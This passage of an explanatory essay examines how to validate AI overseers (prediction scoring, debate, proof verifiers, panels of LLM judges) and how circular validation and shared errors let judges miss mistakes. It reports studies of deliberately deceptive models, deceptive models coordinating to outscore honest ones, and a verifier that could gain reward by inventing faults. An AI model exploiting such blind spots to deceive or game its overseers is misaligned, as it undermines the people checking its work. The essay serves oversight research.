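If reading the adviser's answer raises the probability of a second system's answer from 10% to 20%, the adviser scores log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that honest, informative answers reveal something about the world, which helps predict other honest systems' answers.

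The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high scores. The retrained model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller. Retraining with rewards based on direct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge, much larger than the predicting model, worked less well. This is promising for overseers weaker than the systems they supervise.

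The scores are much more useful in some subjects than in others. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deceptive models also outscored honest ones in one test with four participants, once they made up at least half of the group. Honest models did better against deceptive ones when a smaller model made the predictions, but Qiu and colleagues have no general protection against participants that coordinate.

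In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining language models' answers could identify the right one. They collected 25 answers to each question from each of five models and combined them in several ways, including taking a majority vote and choosing the answer that was more common than the models had predicted. No method reliably beat a single answer, and none did better than chance on questions about future events. On a small set of very hard expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly common answer was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the right answer, and they often made the same mistakes.

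These results are compatible with the success of Mytsyk and colleagues. Their model usually had the correct answer but had to be rewarded for sticking to it. When a question is too hard for all the models, they may have no correct answer for a reward to bring out. The foundation's hardest decisions are probably closer to this case.

### Checking the steps themselves

The panel can check some steps directly, without a vote or prediction. For example, it can use a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that in mathematics and programming, generating more answers helps because a checker can discard the wrong ones.

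The adviser's case for a new blood test might contain these steps:

| Step | How the panel can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier tests failed because they gave too many false alarms | Read the published reports | Whether the reports give the real reason |
| The new method reduced false alarms from 10% to 2% in a pilot study | Recalculate both figures from the data | Whether other patients resemble those in the pilot |
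| A 20% chance of a $10 million benefit is worth a $1 million grant | Multiply to get $2 million | Whether the chance is really 20% |

Every step could pass its check and the recommendation could still be bad. If the true chance of success is 5%, the expected benefit is only $500,000, but the adviser's multiplication is still correct. Even a computer-checked proof depends on its assumptions. A theorem about how a disease spreads is useful to a health ministry only if its assumptions are true of the disease.

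The adviser might also have left something out. For example, the panel could verify every sentence of the recommendation without learning that a company is about to sell a cheaper test. Searching for omissions takes more work than checking citations, and the panel can't know when it has found them all.

Reasoning made of acceptable steps can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose a project needs five things to go right, and the adviser correctly says that each is 80% likely. A panel might accept each step, but if the five are independent, the chance that all of them go right is only 33%.

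Rewarding the adviser for the share of its steps that are verified could also encourage it to add trivial ones. If nine of its ten steps can be verified and the tenth is a guess about the team's ability, adding 90 trivial facts would raise the verified share from 90% to 99%, but the decision would still depend on the guess.

### Debate between AI systems

Debate could help the panel find omissions and weak steps. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If one system says the blood test is promising, the other gains by pointing out the cheaper rival. The first can dispute this, and they continue until they reach a point small enough for the judge to check, so the judge never has to examine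 the whole argument.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate reading-comprehension questions about stories the judges could not read. The debaters could show the judges verified quotations. Compared with having no help, hearing the debates raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for language-model judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In the forecasting tournament, however, rewarding reasoning produced more persuasive justifications and less accurate forecasts. The results may differ because debaters face an opponent who can rebut their arguments.

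Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, using weaker language models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had been told to argue for a randomly chosen answer. They were also more accurate with debate than on their own when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judges answer alone.

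In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge could settle many disputes by looking at a quotation. A quotation can also settle a debate about a grant if the systems disagree about what a study found. If they disagree about whether a research team will overcome a new problem, there is no passage to quote, and the judge may choose whichever side sounds more convincing. Both systems may also accept a false premise, and then neither will challenge it.

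### Consistent, in agreement and wrong

In their August 2020 study, Karger and colleagues also asked their forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19. The median forecasts were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Almost 379,000 people died in 2020, and almost 317,000 more died in the first nine months of 2021. A single pandemic can surprise good forecasters, and the 2020 figure was within the range they considered plausible. But someone whose forecasts matched the group's median would have looked like an excellent forecaster when judged by agreement with the group, even though those forecasts were far too low.

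The foundation's adviser could make a similar mistake for years. Suppose it gives each of 100 proposals a 20% chance of success, and all its other estimates are consistent with that figure. A separate panel also estimates 20%. Every citation and calculation is correct, and two AI systems debating the proposals never dispute the figure. The true chance is 5%, but the adviser, the panel and both AI systems took their figure from published accounts of similar projects, which leave out most of the failures.

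The checks would have caught an adviser that gave a 20% chance of success and a 90% chance of failure, or one that misquoted its sources. But they can't distinguish the foundation's adviser, whose 20% is too high, from one whose 20% is right. Each grant costs $1 million and each success brings a benefit of $10 million, so the foundation would expect the 100 projects to return $200 million on $100 million of grants. Their true expected return is $50 million.

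## When does validation become circular?

Validation becomes circular when it tests an overseer against evidence that depends on the judgement being tested. Such evidence tends to favour the overseer whether or not its judgement is sound. The foundation's adviser, its panel and two debating AI systems all accepted a 20% chance of success because they relied on the same published accounts. Someone who cited the panel's approval as support for the adviser, and the debaters' lack of objection as support for the panel, would have counted those accounts three times.

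### How the circle forms

Validation is most clearly circular when a language model judges the work and a similar model supplied the "correct" answers. Wahi (*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, 2026) needed reference scores for code quality in 54 software directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores came within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. A judge that shared the labelling model's mistakes would do well on those 39, and Wahi admits that most of the benchmark measures agreement with a model. Wrong labels can also do damage when a system learns from them. In one of Wahi's legal projects, a corrupted label led an automated optimiser to delete correct compliance rules from an AI system's instructions.

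A rubric can seem more valid than it is when the people who wrote it also write the answers used to test it. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain. For 33 questions, the writers also supplied ideal answers, which other experts graded without knowing their origin. These answers met 94.9% of the checklist items, while the best AI model met 61.9% across all the questions. Part of that gap may exist because the writers knew what they considered essential, and because they had revised each question or checklist until an AI model met no more than 60% of the checklist. The graders also ranked the expert's answer first 74% of the time, and these overall preferences depend less on the checklists. The experts' answers were therefore probably better, but by less than the checklist scores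 suggest.

A foundation might also validate one proxy only against another. Suppose step scores have a correlation of 0.7 with citations after two years, and citations after two years have a correlation of 0.7 with success after ten. The scores could still be unrelated to success:

lowest possible correlation = 0.7 × 0.7 − √[(1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)] = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

Validation could become circular if a panel and early readers both favour fashionable topics, while the link between citations and later success comes from the quality of the findings.

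Experts may also share the theory being tested. In 1987 a panel of cardiologists would probably have approved the argument for suppressing premature heartbeats after a heart attack, and a second panel would probably have agreed. Only counting deaths could have shown whether they were right. The expert labels in *TASTE* have a similar limit because they record preferences, not results.

### Two judges in perfect agreement

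Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts succeed and 40 fail. Two judges each pass all 60 successes and the same 30 failures. They agree on every attempt, and nobody could tell from their verdicts that 30 of the 90 attempts they pass, or one in three, are failures.

Now suppose the second judge is just as lenient but makes its mistakes independently. Each judge still passes three-quarters of the failures, but often different ones. On average the results would be:

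| | Same errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that both judges pass | 30 | 22.5 |
| Failures that only one judge passes | 0 | 15 |
| Failures that both judges reject | 10 | 2.5 |
| Agreement between the judges | 100% | 85% |

Each of the 15 disagreements proves that one judge is wrong, even if nobody ever learns the outcome. The foundation could also estimate the total number of failures, if it knew that the errors were independent and that neither judge rejects successes. Each judge rejects 10 attempts, and 2.5 of them are also among the other's rejections, so each judge catches about a quarter of all failures:

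estimated failures = 10 × 10 / 2.5 = 40

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. For the two judges with identical errors, the formula gives 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, which would wrongly suggest that they had caught every failure.

If the judges' errors were independent, the problem would be visible, but both judges would still pass 22.5 failures, or 27% of the attempts they both pass.

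Real judges usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the judges wrongly pass shares p₁ and p₂ of the failures, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of failures that both pass = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the example, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.75, so the number of disagreements is 15 × (1 − ρ).

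### How often AI models share errors

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge whether fixed claims were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25, which would reduce the 15 disagreements to about 11. Even so, after adjusting for some models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

Choosing judges from different model families helped very little. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activity another way, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often each judge errs also matters, and a judge from another family may err more often.

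Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two judges both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they have made the same mistake. In an example from the paper, two judges both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one, so the contradictions reveal six shared errors. In the other four pairs, both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, which can't be distinguished from correct agreement without an answer key. The foundation could use this method to find a minimum rate of shared error, but a result of zero would not show that its judges share no errors.

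*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often models that get the same question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time in one collection, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time in the other, where it would give 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

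Shared errors can then distort the scores that one model gives another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade 39 others without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher grades to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation arises because good models resemble each other, but the relation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although they scored 41% and 51%, respectively, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI overseers will share more blind spots as people rely on them more.

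Large panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other. With k judges and an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on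 90.5%, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

Some of these "shared errors" may be errors in the answer key. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many sentences on which they disagreed. If the majority was wrong, nine models that were right would appear to have made the same mistake. This matters less for the multiple-choice exams, whose answers are less disputed.

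### What none of the judges can see

Judges can share a blind spot even if they were trained on entirely different data, because they may all lack the same information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range. In one set of tests, the most capable judge scored 0.217 for finding errors without the source material, while a mid-priced judge with the material scored 0.336.

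Following an uninformed judge's feedback can be worse than having no judge. In another test, a system's answers initially met 84% of the instructions. After the system revised them using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions, they met 70%. A system told to revise its answers without feedback reached 87%. A second panel given the same documents as the foundation's first panel would likewise miss whatever the adviser left out.

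A trusted reference answer can keep validation from becoming circular. In 2025 Michael Krumdick and colleagues found that language models were much worse at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves. A small judge given human-written reference answers agreed with human graders more than a much stronger judge given model-written ones. But the judge has to use the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade by them. The judges often followed their own beliefs instead. A judge could likewise ignore a human reference written to correct its false belief.

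The reference also has to come from people who don't share the judges' mistakes. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that when the reference does share them, the usual corrections for shared error fail undetected. The paper proposes a way to measure how much the reference shares the judges' errors, but every real panel tested failed the method's required preliminary check.

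Judges can instead look for evidence themselves, by running code or reading the original studies. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that these judges did better on some benchmarks but not on others. A judge checking the funding adviser could find an omitted competitor, but it could not look up whether a project will succeed.

### Checking the checker

A foundation that distrusts its judge might train a second one to check it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. They proceeded as follows:

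1. Mathematicians gave a sample of AI-written proofs a score of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
2. A language model, the verifier, learned to list each proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score.
3. The verifier could earn a full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults, so mathematicians also scored a sample of its reports.
4. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict the scores for those reports, and its ratings became part of the verifier's reward.
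5. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. But training had just rewarded the verifier for high scores from the meta-verifier, so the rise is weak evidence that the reports improved. The researchers also used their final verifier to compare their proof-writing model with rivals on 91 problems of their own. This biases the comparison towards their model, which was trained on the verifier's scores.

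In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones. The verifier checked each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none, the system labelled the proof correct. Repetition works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. A fault with a 10% chance of being detected on each independent attempt has a 99.9% chance of being detected at least once in 64 attempts. But if the verifier can never detect a certain kind of fault, the system will label the proof correct, and the next verifier will learn to pass others like it.

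The project's validation ultimately rested on human experts, who read the finished proofs. They found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs for fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. Their grading is good evidence for the verifier, because the experts could have found errors in proofs it had accepted.

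Expert readers were enough for DeepSeek because a mathematician can establish that a proof is correct by reading it carefully. A grant officer who reads the funding adviser's recommendation can establish only that it is well argued, so the foundation would need real outcomes.

### When mutual support counts

Agreement between imperfect measures can still be useful evidence. Psychologists often have to rely on it because they can't observe anxiety directly to check a test score against it. In their 1955 account of construct validity, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to justify trusting such a test. A theory of anxiety predicts how the scores should relate to many other observations, and the test gains support as those predictions come true.

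People first judged heat by touch, and the thermometer gained credibility partly by agreeing with touch. If that agreement had been the only evidence, the thermometer could never have been more trustworthy than a hand. But samples of the same substance also melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose steadily with the reading. Neither result depended on how anything felt, and either could have turned out otherwise.

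The foundation could make similar predictions about its panel. If the marks measure sound reasoning, they should fall when someone plants an error in a recommendation, stay the same when an editor rewrites the recommendation in plainer language, and rise when the adviser has better evidence. Suppose each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the marks do measure sound reasoning, and a 50% chance if they don't. Each success then multiplies the odds that they do by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Starting from even odds, five independent successes would raise the probability to 95%. If all five predictions depended on one model's verdicts and could only succeed or fail together, their success would count once and raise the probability only to 64%. A prediction that was equally likely to come true either way would not change the odds.

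Cronbach and Meehl recognised that when a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. This gives people an excuse to dismiss the failure. The foundation should therefore write down its predictions, and what would count as failure, before it sees any results. Even if all the predictions succeeded, that would not show that sound reasoning leads to better research.

### Tracing evidence to its source

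The foundation can check its own evidence for circularity in four steps:

1. List each piece of evidence that supports the overseer.
2. Find out who or what decided the right answer in each case, and what that decision relied on. Continue until the trail reaches an observation that does not depend on the overseer's judgement, or leads back to that judgement.
3. Name a specific way in which the overseer could be wrong, and ask whether the evidence would then have come out differently.
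4. Count pieces of evidence with the same source only once.

Suppose the foundation suspects that its panel accepts estimates of success that are too high, because published accounts leave out most failures.

| Evidence for the panel | What decided the right answer | Could it have revealed this error? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI judge agrees with the panel's marks | A model that learned from the same published accounts | Very unlikely |
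| Sample recommendations by panel members earn high marks | The panel itself | No |
| The panel notices planted mistakes in arithmetic | The person who planted them | No |
| High-scored forecasts of replication come true more often | Laboratories that repeated the experiments | Partly, if publications also overstate how often results replicate |
| High-scored grants, chosen at random from the archive, succeed more often | What happened to the projects | Yes, if the foundation also compares the success rate with the estimates |

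Whether validation is circular depends on the suspected error. Planted arithmetic mistakes provide good evidence about whether the panel checks calculations, but no evidence about inflated estimates.

Circularity can be hard to spot if you know only that the labels came from people. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 12 biases, such as a preference for longer answers. They started with human preferences between pairs of answers and added a feature, such as extra length, to the worse answer. They then had a strong model remove any case in which the worse answer now seemed better. This was sensible, because the change might really have improved the answer. But if the filtering model also preferred long answers, it would have removed the cases most likely to expose that bias in other judges.

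The order in which people and models work also matters. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns against letting people rubber-stamp a model's output, and suggests that they start the work and use AI to extend it. The foundation's officers could write their reference judgements before seeing any model's version. If they only approved a model's draft, the records would list a human source for labels that mostly came from the model.
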